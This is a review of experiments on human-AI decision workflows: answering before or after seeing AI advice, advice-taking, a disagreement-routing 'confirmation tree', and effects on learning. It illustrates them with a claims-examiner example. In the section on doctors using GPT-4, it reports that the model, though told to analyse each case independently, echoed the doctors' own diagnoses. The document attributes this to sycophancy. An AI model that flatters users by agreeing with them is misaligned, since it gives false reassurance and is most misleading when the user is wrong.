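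The radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 first answers. Even where the AI disagreed with them, they changed only about one answer in 20. The AI was right on 94% of all findings and the radiologists on 90%, and their final answers differed from the AI's on 11%. When two readers give different yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them is right, so these figures imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements and that the radiologists relied on it too little.

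The order mattered less for critical findings, where a mistake would be most dangerous, than for findings that didn't need immediate care. When the AI flagged a finding that didn't need immediate care, AI-first radiologists marked it as present 76% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged before seeing the AI's answer. For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into diagnosing the critical findings and paid less attention to the triangles. If so, a hospital that had radiologists judge first to prevent life-threatening errors might see little change in those errors.

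The groups also differed in when they asked for a second opinion. Both did so on only about 1% of findings. But when radiologists saw something the AI hadn't flagged, the AI-first group wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the independent-first group. For critical findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. These rates are imprecise, partly because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Still, they suggest that people are less likely to doubt themselves when the AI disagrees if they have already committed to an answer. This matters to employers who hope that disagreement with the AI will prompt reviewers to look again.

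Answering first didn't measurably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but the fastest radiologist took slightly over a minute and the slowest more than six, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The independent-first group felt less strongly that the AI had sped them up, giving an average rating of 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 in the AI-first group. They also found the AI useful on fewer images, 17% compared with 36%. A radiologist who has just completed a list of 33 findings mostly has to go through the same list again to review the AI's output.

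Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that forcing people to think before taking AI advice also reduces their trust in the AI and their willingness to work with it. The radiologists who had answered first were also less keen to use the tool in their daily work (3.2 against 4.2 out of seven), though with so few participants this difference may be due to chance.

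### Why people stick to a first answer

Psychologists study the same reluctance to revise in what they call judge-advisor experiments. A participant makes an estimate, receives someone else's, and then makes a final one. The weight of advice is how far the participant moved as a share of how far away the advice was:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

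The weight is zero if the participant ignored the advice and one if she adopted it completely. If the claims examiner lowers a repair estimate from £3,000 to £2,700 after seeing the model's estimate of £2,000, her weight of advice is 0.3. That is about the average in this research, according to the literature review in *Stuck on Suggestions*.

According to the same review, it is generally rational to give a weight of 0.5 to well-intentioned advice that is independent of one's own estimate. At that weight, the examiner would settle on £2,500. Averaging works because two people who estimate separately make partly different errors, which partly cancel out. If the model is better than she is at pricing repairs, she should move more than halfway toward its estimate.

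Fogliato and colleagues list several reasons why people don't change a decision they have already made. People dislike writing off effort they have already spent, and they look for evidence that they were right. Reopening a finished task is also tiring. Fogliato and colleagues also cite research in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more, although the reversals had improved the results.

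A weight of 0.3 doesn't prove that answering first causes people to discount advice. Researchers need a first estimate to calculate the weight, so everyone in a typical judge-advisor experiment gives one. People might discount advice just as heavily if they saw it before forming a view. The radiologist experiment is better evidence because only one of its groups answered before seeing the AI's output.

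*Stuck on Suggestions* measured how much experts' final estimates were influenced by an AI's estimate and by their own earlier one. Its 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. On average, the final estimate was 4.4 points higher when the AI's estimate was 10 points higher, and 5.5 points higher when the expert's own earlier estimate was 10 points higher. For half of the images, participants had only 10 seconds per image, and the two effects were almost equal, at 4.8 points for the AI's estimate and 5.0 for their own.

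So these experts gave the AI more weight than people usually give to advice. One reason may be that people take advice from algorithms more readily than advice from other people. The review mentions an average weight of about 0.45 in one set of experiments with algorithms, and about 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI's help. Another may be the two-week gap, since people are less committed to an estimate they made two weeks ago than to an answer they entered ten seconds ago. The 5.5 points may show only that the same expert tends to judge the same image similarly both times. Because all the participants worked without the AI first, the study can't show what effect a different order would have had.

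On average, the AI made the estimates more accurate. Without the time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But a common genetic test requires at least 25% tumour cells, and the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. In 38 of those cases, their first estimate had been on the correct side. Help that makes most estimates more accurate can therefore still harm decisions that depend on a threshold.

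### Doctors diagnosing with GPT-4

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors or a chatbot should answer first. They recruited 70 US doctors, almost all in internal medicine and just over half still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases describing real patients. For each case, the doctors listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Two physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the answers.

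The AI-first doctors pasted the case into a customised version of GPT-4 and could use its analysis from the beginning. The independent-first doctors wrote their answers using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into GPT-4, and finally revised or kept their answers. The average score was 75% with conventional resources only. With the AI, it was 85% for the AI-first group and 82% for the independent-first group.

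| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first over conventional resources | 9.9 | 4.7 to 15 |
| Independent-first over conventional resources | 6.8 | 4.0 to 9.6 |
| AI-first over independent-first | 3.0 | −1.7 to 7.6 |

The AI improved the doctors' scores in either order, but the difference between 85% and 82% is not reliable. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The result is compatible with either a substantial advantage or a small disadvantage from showing the AI's answer first.

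The 75% is the independent-first group's score before they consulted the AI, since no separate group worked with conventional resources alone. Their 6.8-point improvement therefore includes any gain they would have made from going over a case a second time without the AI.

Order seemed to matter more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that a doctor would act on. The AI-first group did 8.9 points better on these, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. This result deserves some caution because it was one of several secondary comparisons. The researchers also assigned whole sessions of up to five doctors to the same order, which gives less certainty than assigning each doctor separately, and their analysis did not account for this.

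Answering first didn't fully protect the independent-first doctors from bad advice. After they consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12. Neither group did better than GPT-4 alone, which averaged 87%. When the AI is this much better than the user at the task, a user who keeps her first answer over the AI's will usually be choosing the worse one.

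The independent-first doctors took an average of 688 seconds per case and the AI-first doctors 631, a difference that could be due to chance. But six people in the independent-first group didn't always follow the instructions. Some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answers. When the researchers left these six out, the group's average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant. At those speeds, a doctor gets through about five cases an hour by answering first and nearly six by starting with the AI.

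Unlike the radiologists, the doctors didn't mind answering first. In both groups, at least 95% said they would use the tool in their daily work. They had volunteered for a study of AI, so they may have liked it to begin with, but the tool also gave them more information than the column of red triangles the radiologists saw. After the doctor and the AI had each analysed the case, GPT-4 wrote a table of the candidate diagnoses that showed whether each came from the doctor, the AI or both, with a short critique of the evidence. The doctor could then discuss the case with the AI before submitting a final answer.

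The two groups differed in more than the order of the answers, which makes the effect of order harder to isolate. The synthesis appeared automatically for the independent-first doctors, right after the AI's recommendations, whereas the AI-first doctors could choose whether to see it. GPT-4 also failed to display it in 10% of the independent-first cases.

### When the AI has read the doctor's answer

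The trial also showed that a doctor who pastes her diagnoses into a chatbot can influence its answer, a problem that radiologists working with an image classifier don't have. Everett and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's. While reading the transcripts, they began to suspect that it wasn't, so they checked 58 cases, half from each group.

GPT-4's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 3% of cases when it had not seen the doctor's answer, and in 48% when it had. For the recommended next steps, the overlap was complete in 24% and 52% of cases, respectively. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. It covered only two of the six patients and relied on another AI model to decide whether two phrases meant the same thing. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 48%.

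The likely cause is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. Everett and colleagues link it to training that rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, since people tend to like being agreed with. Even if the model is told to ignore the doctor's diagnoses, they remain in the conversation and can affect what it writes next.

This undermines one of the main benefits of a second opinion. If the claims examiner enters "refer" and the model reaches the same answer independently, she has good reason to be more confident. If the model has read her answer first, its agreement is much weaker evidence that she is right, and it is most misleading when she is wrong. The same effect may also explain part of the three-point gap between the two groups of doctors. An AI that repeats a doctor's own ideas adds less, so the independent-first group may have received worse advice.

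Software can keep the clinician's view from influencing the model by giving the model the case alone and saving its answer before letting it read what the clinician wrote. Each then answers before seeing the other's answer. Chatbots that rely on the user to paste things in the right order don't ensure this. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) instructs the model to ask whether the clinician would like to share an assessment "before I begin my independent analysis". If she declines, the model provides an independent second opinion by analysing the case alone, then invites her to add her reasoning.

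### Mock criminal cases with a wrong verdict

Lay people hold on to their first answers less firmly than the radiologists did. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of the defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave ratings that matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

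In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the rating gave the answer that the testimony supported, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first. The first group was still working without the AI at this point, so this gap is not strong evidence for answering first. When they then saw the AI's rating and had to confirm or modify it, their accuracy dropped to 43%. The AI-first group had scored 34% at the same step, and the difference between 43% and 34% could easily be chance.

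Only 10 of the 74 people who had judged first and 15 of the 76 in the AI-first group adopted the AI's wrong rating outright. There were only three possible ratings, so the other wrong answers must have been "medium", from 32 people in the judge-first group and 35 in the AI-first group. The AI's main effect was to leave people undecided about cases in which all the witnesses pointed the same way.

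The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three with a wrong AI rating. This time people judged guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. For defendants whom the witnesses cleared, people who hadn't yet seen the AI's wrong rating gave an average of 18, compared with 28 for those who had seen it. For defendants whom the witnesses incriminated, the averages were 80 and 71. Once again, the advantage of answering first disappeared when everyone had seen the AI's ratings. At the confirm-or-modify step, 31% of the people who had judged first got all three wrongly rated cases right, compared with 30% of the AI-first group.

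In these experiments, answering first protected people's initial answers from the AI's errors, but not their final ones. This may be partly because the participants were not professionals defending a professional judgment, and the screen layout may also have contributed. In the X-ray experiment, a radiologist's own answers stayed in place unless she changed them. Agudo and colleagues asked people to confirm or modify the AI's rating, so anyone who wanted to keep a different answer had to click "modify" and enter it again. They copied this layout from RisCanvi, a tool that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Its users reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. If an employer has reviewers answer first to protect against AI errors, it should probably keep the reviewer's answer as the default after the AI's appears.

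Other experiments with lay people and criminal justice algorithms have had mixed results. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen (2019), in which people predicted whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Those who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's, and again afterwards, were the most accurate, though Fogliato and colleagues call the gain marginal. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, also from 2019, people who had already predicted whether a defendant would reoffend seldom changed their minds after seeing a computer's prediction, perhaps because they knew the program was right only 68% of the time. An earlier experiment by Fogliato and two other colleagues found no effect of order.

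### Asking for evidence instead of a first answer

Employers can also make people check an AI's claims without requiring them to answer first. The language-learning company Duolingo runs an English exam that people take at home, and staff called proctors review the video for signs of cheating. One of the company's AI systems looks for typing patterns that suggest the test taker is copying a text. *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, 2025) describes a study in which researchers added fake copying alerts to past sessions where nobody had cheated, then gave the sessions to proctors as ordinary work.

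*Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026), a talk by a Duolingo engineer, reports that the proctors usually scored above 90% on accuracy checks but upheld half of the fabricated alerts. Duolingo then changed its guidelines to tell proctors that an alert was only preliminary and that they had to find independent evidence in the video before upholding it. Proctors still saw the alert first.

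The share of fabricated alerts that they rejected rose from 50% to 71%, and the share of genuine alerts that they rejected rose from 9% to 13%. These figures come from two successive studies, not from groups that Duolingo assigned at random, so something other than the new guidelines may explain the changes. If the guidelines caused both changes, they led to 21 more correct decisions per 100 false alerts and four fewer per 100 genuine ones. They would then increase the number of correct decisions as long as more than about one alert in six was false. A lower share could reasonably be enough to justify them, because universities and visa officials use the results, and a false accusation may do more damage than a missed cheat.

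Fogliato and colleagues propose a similar measure for radiology. They would show the AI's output from the start, but when a radiologist disagrees with a confident AI on a critical finding, they would ask for written reasons or a second radiologist's opinion. This puts the extra work on people who disagree with the AI, whereas Duolingo demands evidence from people who agree with it. Agreeing then takes less effort than disagreeing, which makes sense only if the AI is nearly always right when it is confident.

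### How often the AI has to be wrong

The calculation for Duolingo also applies to answering first. If answering before the AI lowers people's accuracy by *a* when the AI is right and raises it by *b* when the AI is wrong, then it improves their accuracy overall when the AI is wrong in more than *a*/(*a* + *b*) of cases.

For the clear-cut findings in the X-ray experiment, answering first lowered radiologists' accuracy by about two percentage points when the AI was right (*a*) and raised it by about four when the AI was wrong (*b*). The AI would have had to be wrong on more than a third of findings for answering first to improve accuracy overall, and it was wrong on only 6% of all findings. At that error rate, in every 1,000 findings, radiologists who answered first would lose about 19 correct answers on the 940 that the AI got right and gain two or three on the 60 that it got wrong.

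These numbers are rough. The two-point loss is only slightly larger than the noise in the experiment. If the true loss were zero, answering first would protect people from wrong AI answers without lowering their accuracy. The trial with the doctors gives some evidence that the loss is real. GPT-4 was much better at the cases than the doctors were, and the group that saw its answer first did, if anything, slightly better.

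The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose following the insurer's model costs £200 when it wrongly refers an honest claim for investigation, and £10,000 when it wrongly approves a staged collision. Answering first could then be worthwhile even if it led to more mistakes in total, as long as it prevented enough of the expensive ones.

An average error rate can also hide large differences between types of case. A model that is right on 95% of all motor claims may be right on only 60% of those with two drivers who know each other. The insurer could require a first answer for that type of claim and show the recommendation immediately for the rest. Fogliato and colleagues suggest choosing the order according to the AI's confidence. This would work when the AI's confidence is low, but not when it is wrong with high confidence, which is when people most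 need protection.

The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial used GPT-4 in the winter of 2024–25. If newer models make fewer mistakes, having professionals answer first will do less to improve the accuracy of immediate decisions, and preserving skill will become the main reason to require it. None of these experiments measured whether answering first preserves skill. The doctors worked for an hour and the radiologists for two sessions of 20 images, and nobody tested them without the AI afterwards.

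## Keeping human and AI judgments separate and sending disagreements to a second person

In the X-ray experiment, the radiologists who answered first also gave the final answer, which was nearly always the same as their first. An employer could instead keep the first answer unchanged and ask someone else to settle any disagreement with the AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) evaluated such a workflow, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree, in *Beyond AI advice*.

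Suppose a claims examiner only has to choose between "pay" and "refer". She decides without seeing the model's recommendation, and the model isn't given her decision. If both answers are "pay", the insurer pays. If she enters "refer" and the model recommends "pay", the file goes to a colleague, who also works without the model and whose decision is final. This means at least one person always supports the outcome.

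The tree starts like independent-first judgment, but the examiner never revises her answer. Because she gets no advice, the outcome depends on how well she and her colleague judge claims on their own, not on how well she can tell good advice from bad. The model also can't echo her opinion the way GPT-4 echoed the doctors' diagnoses.

### Ten old data sets, recombined

Berger and colleagues simulated the tree using ten data sets from earlier studies, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, rather than running it in a workplace. For each case, they paired up the people who had judged it unaided, added the AI's answer, and calculated how often the tree would have reached the right decision. They compared this with how often people were right when the AI advised them.

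The tree was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3), although the intervals for four individual data sets included zero.

The studies had collected their unaided answers in different ways, which affects what the comparison means:

| Who gave the unaided answers | Task | Tree's gain over AI advice, in points |
|---|---|---|
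| The same people, just before they saw the advice | Predicting rearrest | 5.8 |
| | Spotting deepfake videos | 4.6 |
| | Judging skin lesions (20 dermatologists) | 4.7 |
| The same people, in an earlier round | Diagnosing skin cancer (109 clinicians) | 3.3 |
| | Classifying growths in colonoscopy videos, experts | 2.2 |
| | The same videos, non-experts | 1.1 |
| Different people | Spotting fake hotel reviews | 6.6 |
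| | Judging news headlines | 3.0 |
| | Rating book reviews as positive or negative | 2.2 |
| | Rating beer reviews as positive or negative | 0.2 |

In the rearrest, deepfake and smaller skin-lesion studies, the people with AI advice answered on their own before seeing it. The tree, which sends disagreements to a second unaided person, was about five points more accurate than letting the first person reconsider. The evidence from the 20 dermatologists is weak, because they judged only 24 images and the interval runs from −3 to 12 points. The rearrest data come from the experiment in which Fogliato and two colleagues found no effect of order, so asking people to answer first may not have improved their final decisions, although it did provide the answers needed for the tree.

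A calculation like this can't show how people would behave in the actual workflow, because nobody in the data knew they were breaking a tie. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and the model had disagreed, so she might look harder or try to guess which answer was the model's.

The tree was also 11.9 points less accurate than AI advice when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because it was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. An insurer that loses far more on a staged collision than on a needless investigation might not accept that trade-off.

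The reason lies in how each method settles disagreements. When the AI was right and the person had first answered wrongly, people who received its advice switched to the correct answer only 34% of the time, while the tree's second person chose it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, 80% of the advised people kept their correct answer, but only 47% of the tie-breakers agreed with it. (In the four data sets that compared different people, Berger and colleagues had to infer the advice-taking rates from differences between the groups.)

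At these rates, the tree gains 37 points over the advised person each time the AI is right in a disagreement and loses 33 each time the AI is wrong. The tree is therefore more accurate if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. In the ten data sets, the AI was right in roughly 60%.

### A worked example

Let *p* be the share of cases that a person gets right alone and *m* the share that the model gets right. If everyone's errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

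*pm* + *p*(1 − *m*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*mp*

The three terms cover the ways to reach a correct decision: the examiner and the model are both right, the examiner and her colleague are right but the model is wrong, or the model and her colleague are right but the examiner is wrong.

For a lone reviewer who answers first and then sees the advice, let *t* be the share of correct opposing advice that she takes, and *w* the share of wrong opposing advice that she takes. Her accuracy is

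*pm* + *p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*mt*

This assumes that she never changes her mind when the model agrees with her.

On a difficult type of claim, the examiner might be right 75% of the time and the model 80%. Both are right on 60% of claims, only the examiner on 15%, and only the model on 20%, so a colleague decides the 35% on which they disagree. If the colleague is also right 75% of the time, this process gets 60 + 11.25 + 15 = 86.25% of claims right.

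If the examiner works alone and takes the model's advice at the rates in the ten data sets, she keeps her answer on 80% of the claims where only she is right and switches to the model's answer on 34% of the claims where only the model is right. With the 60% of claims that both get right, her total is 60 + 12 + 6.8 = 78.8%, slightly less than the 80% the insurer would get by using the model without her.

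But the tree's 86.3% accuracy figure is too high. With the tie-breaker rates that Berger and colleagues observed, 47% and 71%, its accuracy is 60 + 7.1 + 14.2 = 81.3%. That is still 2.5 points above the lone examiner, and a little more than one point above the model.

Much of the lone examiner's shortfall comes from rejecting too much advice, correct or not. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, to separate this tendency from the ability to tell correct advice from wrong. They measure the ability as *d′* = *z*(*t*) − *z*(*w*), where *t* is the percentage of correct advice she takes, *w* is the percentage of wrong advice she takes, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A *d′* of zero means she can't tell correct advice from wrong at all. Taking 34% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong gives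 a *d′* of about 0.43, which is poor.

If an examiner with the same poor ability had no leaning for or against advice, she would accept 58% of the correct advice and 42% of the wrong advice, and her accuracy would be 80.5%. If she leaned towards the model by the best possible amount, her accuracy would be 81.1%, about the same as the tree's, and the insurer wouldn't need a second person. But she would then accept the model's answer in most disagreements, including about two-thirds of those in which she was right.

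AI explanations didn't reliably solve the problem. In four of the data sets, people had also received explanations or extra information about the AI, in 16 variants altogether. The tree was more accurate than these people in 11 variants, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three came from the hotel-review study, where people were right 51% of the time on their own and the AI 87%. Showing people the AI's answer together with its accuracy made them six percentage points more accurate than the tree. By the formula, the tree would get only 69% of those reviews right, because the tie-breaker would settle disagreements about as well as chance.

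### When people and AI make the same mistakes

If errors were independent, the colleague in the example would be right 75% of the time whether or not the model was right. The observed rates of 71% and 47% differ so much because some cases are hard for everyone. A blurred photograph or a well-rehearsed false statement can mislead the examiner, her colleague and the model alike.

In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated how this overlap affects the tree's accuracy. The tree can outperform both the AI and a majority vote of three people if the AI is slightly more accurate than a person and its decisions don't match people's too closely. As the overlap grows, that advantage shrinks and then disappears. In six real data sets, of which only the deepfake videos are also among the ten, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than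 the majority vote. It was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, even for predictions of rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than individual people.

More recent AI models also make many of the same errors as people. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many about whether an AI system had behaved deceptively or unsafely. Committees of three unassisted people were right on about 76% of the questions that Anthropic's model Sonnet got right, but on only 37% of those it got wrong. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, where zero means no relation and one means identical errors, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Replacing the human tie-breaker with another AI model would save money, but on these figures the second model would be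 more likely than a person to repeat the first one's mistakes.

The overlap was larger when people had AI assistance. When they could choose from a list of Sonnet's candidate answers, the committees' accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 37% to 21%. Accuracy fell similarly with a different form of assistance from Gemini. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect, but the pattern is what one would expect if assistance spreads the AI's errors to the people checking it. The tree prevents this spread, but not the errors that people and AI would share anyway.

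*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction when forecasting. Prompting the model to correct for human errors, argue against the obvious answer or draw on different information did not reliably change this.

Shared errors do the most damage when the examiner and the model agree, because the tree then accepts their answer without further review. In the worked example, about 8% of the agreed decisions would be wrong if the examiner's and the model's errors were independent, and about 15% if the correlation between them were 0.41. A manager could easily miss this increase. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the underlying mistake, called correlation neglect, in which a person treats overlapping evidence from herself and the AI as independent and so counts part of it twice. To find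 out how often agreed decisions are wrong, the insurer would also have to send a random sample of agreed claims to a colleague.

### What the second person costs

The average number of people per case is one plus the share of disagreements:

1 + *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*m*

In the example this is 1.35, so an insurer with 20 examiners would need the equivalent of seven more to break ties, if a tie-breaker spends as long on a claim as the first examiner. In the ten data sets, the share of cases that needed a second person ranged from 20% for the colonoscopy experts to 49% for the fake hotel reviews.

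The tree saves work for employers who already have several people judge every case. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram independently. With the tree, the AI would do one of those readings, and a second radiologist would see only the cases where the AI and the first radiologist disagreed. In the companion paper, the tree used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a majority vote, which needs two people for every case and a third when they disagree.

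The tree's accuracy depends on who settles the disagreements. In the five data sets where the same people had judged cases with and without AI, Berger and colleagues sorted those people into low, middle and high performers. When a low performer's disagreements with the AI went to a high performer, the tree was 17 points more accurate than giving the low performer AI advice. When they went to another low performer, it was about one point less accurate. An insurer would therefore do well to have its best examiners settle disagreements. Using them only for those cases also limits how much of their time it needs.

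The insurer can also adjust which errors the tree makes. If the model produces a probability of fraud, the insurer chooses the cut-off above which the model recommends "refer". With a very low cut-off, the model recommends referring almost every claim, so the insurer pays only if both people would pay. With a very high cut-off, the insurer refers a claim only if both people would refer it. A low cut-off would catch more staged collisions but would also lead to more investigations of honest customers.

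### Letting the AI decide some cases alone

The tree requires a person to approve every decision. If an employer can instead let the AI decide some cases alone, also collecting people's own assessments adds almost no accuracy, according to the August 2026 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025).

The researchers asked about 1,500 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, could search the web, and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements with a probability of 0.7 were true. They then estimated *V*(*x*), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the probability *x*.

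This function shows when the AI should decide and when a person should. Someone who always follows the AI is right with a probability of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. At *x* = 0.5, they would be right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. But when *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better to follow the AI, because they gave too much weight to their own information. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to send the uncertain statements to people, showing them the AI's probability.

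Agarwal and colleagues tested this policy and four others on new participants:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad AI ratings | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

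The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. To see what human assessments could add, Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical classifier that combined each person's stated probability with the AI's in the most accurate way they could find. It scored 75.3%, only 0.4 points more than the best policy. People's assessments were hardly ever a good reason to overrule the AI when it was confident. When it was uncertain, people had already combined their own assessments with the AI's about as well as the classifier could. The researchers also point out that people may exaggerate their answers to get their way if they know a formula will weigh them.

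Their method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees, not on how the AI words it or which cases produced it. This assumption would be badly wrong if people and the AI relied on the same information, but in this experiment the overlap was small. When people worked without AI, the correlation between their assessments and the AI's was 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones. The predictions from the first experiment were all within 1.6 points of the second experiment's results, so the assumption seems good enough for this task.

 

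Differences between the study and the tree make the result weaker evidence against the tree. The classifier used one person's assessment per statement, whereas the tree sends disagreements to a second person. People also gave their assessments after seeing the AI's probability, and they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was undecided. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this lost effort barely reduced the quality of people's information, but they didn't test a classifier on answers people gave before seeing the AI's probability. Their participants were also lay people checking facts, not professionals with years of training.

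Still, Shi and colleagues reached a similar result when they tried to choose between human and AI answers. A selector that picked the right answer whenever either the unassisted committee or Sonnet had it would have scored 78.0%, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. They then ran 260 tests of real selection rules based on how confident each side was. Half the tests used unassisted human answers and half used AI-assisted ones. Even the best rule in each test averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, so the rules couldn't reliably find the cases where a human answer would have corrected the AI's.

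### As the AI gets better

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how their best policy would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access that classified 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. They based these estimates on how people responded to GPT-4o in 2024. The share of statements sent to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the policy's advantage over the AI alone would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than Sol's accuracy alone.

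The same calculation for the tree, with an examiner who is right 75% of the time, gives:

| Model's accuracy alone | Lone examiner who revises | Tree, observed tie-breaker rates | Tree, independent errors | Claims needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76.5% | 75.5% | 82.5% | 40% |
| 80% | 78.8% | 81.3% | 86.3% | 35% |
| 90% | 81.2% | 87.0% | 90.0% | 30% |
| 95% | 82.3% | 89.9% | 91.9% | 28% |

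With the observed tie-breaker rates, the model alone overtakes the tree once it is right on about 83% of claims. Even with independent errors, it does so at 90%. These figures assume that the tie-breaker and advice-taking rates stay constant, though both would probably change with a much better model.

The second person's workload falls slowly as the model becomes more accurate, because most of the remaining disagreements come from the examiner's mistakes. With a 95% accurate model, the second person would still have to judge more than a quarter of the claims, and the model would be right in about 86% of those disagreements.

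If the law or the insurer's policy requires a person to approve every claim, the tree looks better. Its lead over the lone examiner grows from 2.5 points with an 80% accurate model to almost 8 with a 95% accurate one. The insurer could get a higher score by telling the examiner to nearly always follow the model, but her approval would then mean very little.

### Practice for the first reviewer

As AI accuracy rises, the case for the tree depends more on whether it keeps people skilled. Under the tree, the examiner would decide all 8,800 of her yearly claims unaided, compared with 440 under a 5% quota of AI-free cases. She would also have less reason to enter a rough guess than under ordinary independent-first judgment, because she couldn't change it after seeing the model's answer.

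Berger and colleagues mention deskilling as a reason to keep human and AI judgments apart, but their data can't show whether the tree prevents it. No study has measured how well people judge cases alone after months of using the tree. The basic tree also gives the first reviewer no feedback, although the insurer could show her the model's answer and her colleague's decision once the claim was closed.

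Running the tree on every claim would be an expensive way to provide practice. The insurer could instead use it only for the two claims a day that the examiner decides without AI under a 5% quota. At the disagreement rate in the worked example, this would add less than one claim a day to a colleague's work, and it would catch some of the extra mistakes the examiner makes without AI.

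## What answering before AI help does to later unaided performance

To find out whether answering first keeps people skilled, researchers have to test them without the AI afterward. Few experiments do this, and those that do have mostly tested students, online workers and junior programmers, who were learning something new or brushing up on something old. In one large experiment, some participants had to attempt each problem before they saw the answer. Most of the other experiments compared AI with no AI, or one kind of AI help with another, so they provide only indirect evidence about answering first.

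### Trying a maths problem before or after seeing the answer

In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had about 1,200 online workers practise high-school maths with different kinds of help, then solve similar problems without help. According to EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, participants did only two practice problems, played a game for a minute and then did two test problems.

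The researchers randomly assigned people to six conditions. In three, people attempted each practice problem before seeing the correct answer. In the other three, they saw the answer first and then worked on the problem. Within each set of three, one group got only the answer, one also got a standard explanation from GPT-4, and one also got an explanation from a version of GPT-4 prompted to teach like a human tutor. For example, if a problem left a number unspecified, the tutor version might suggest making up a convenient value for it.

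People who tried the problems before getting help did better on the test, whichever kind of help they got. EdTech Evolved reports an advantage of more than 10% among those who received explanations. People also learned more from explanations than from the answer alone, and Kumar and colleagues found that explanations helped most when people had already tried the problem.

The people who saw the answer first looked very competent during practice. Those who also got explanations got 85% to 90% of the practice problems right but only 50% to 60% of the test problems, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields.

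This experiment closely matches the choice between AI-first and independent-first workflows, because both groups worked on every practice problem and differed only in whether they had already seen the answer. However, a claims examiner gets worse feedback than the learners did. They saw the correct answer, often with the reasoning behind it, while the insurer's model gives her a recommendation that may be wrong. In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues tried explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People still learned more from these than from seeing only the correct answer, though less than from correct explanations. Apparently people can learn a sound method from a flawed explanation, but they can't learn one from a bare "pay" or "refer".

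The researchers pointed out that they had studied only short-term learning on multiple-choice questions, according to The Decoder's *From AI to A+*. A person can easily remember for one minute that distance equals rate times time. The study did not test whether trying the problem first would help her remember it better a month later, which is what matters to an employer.

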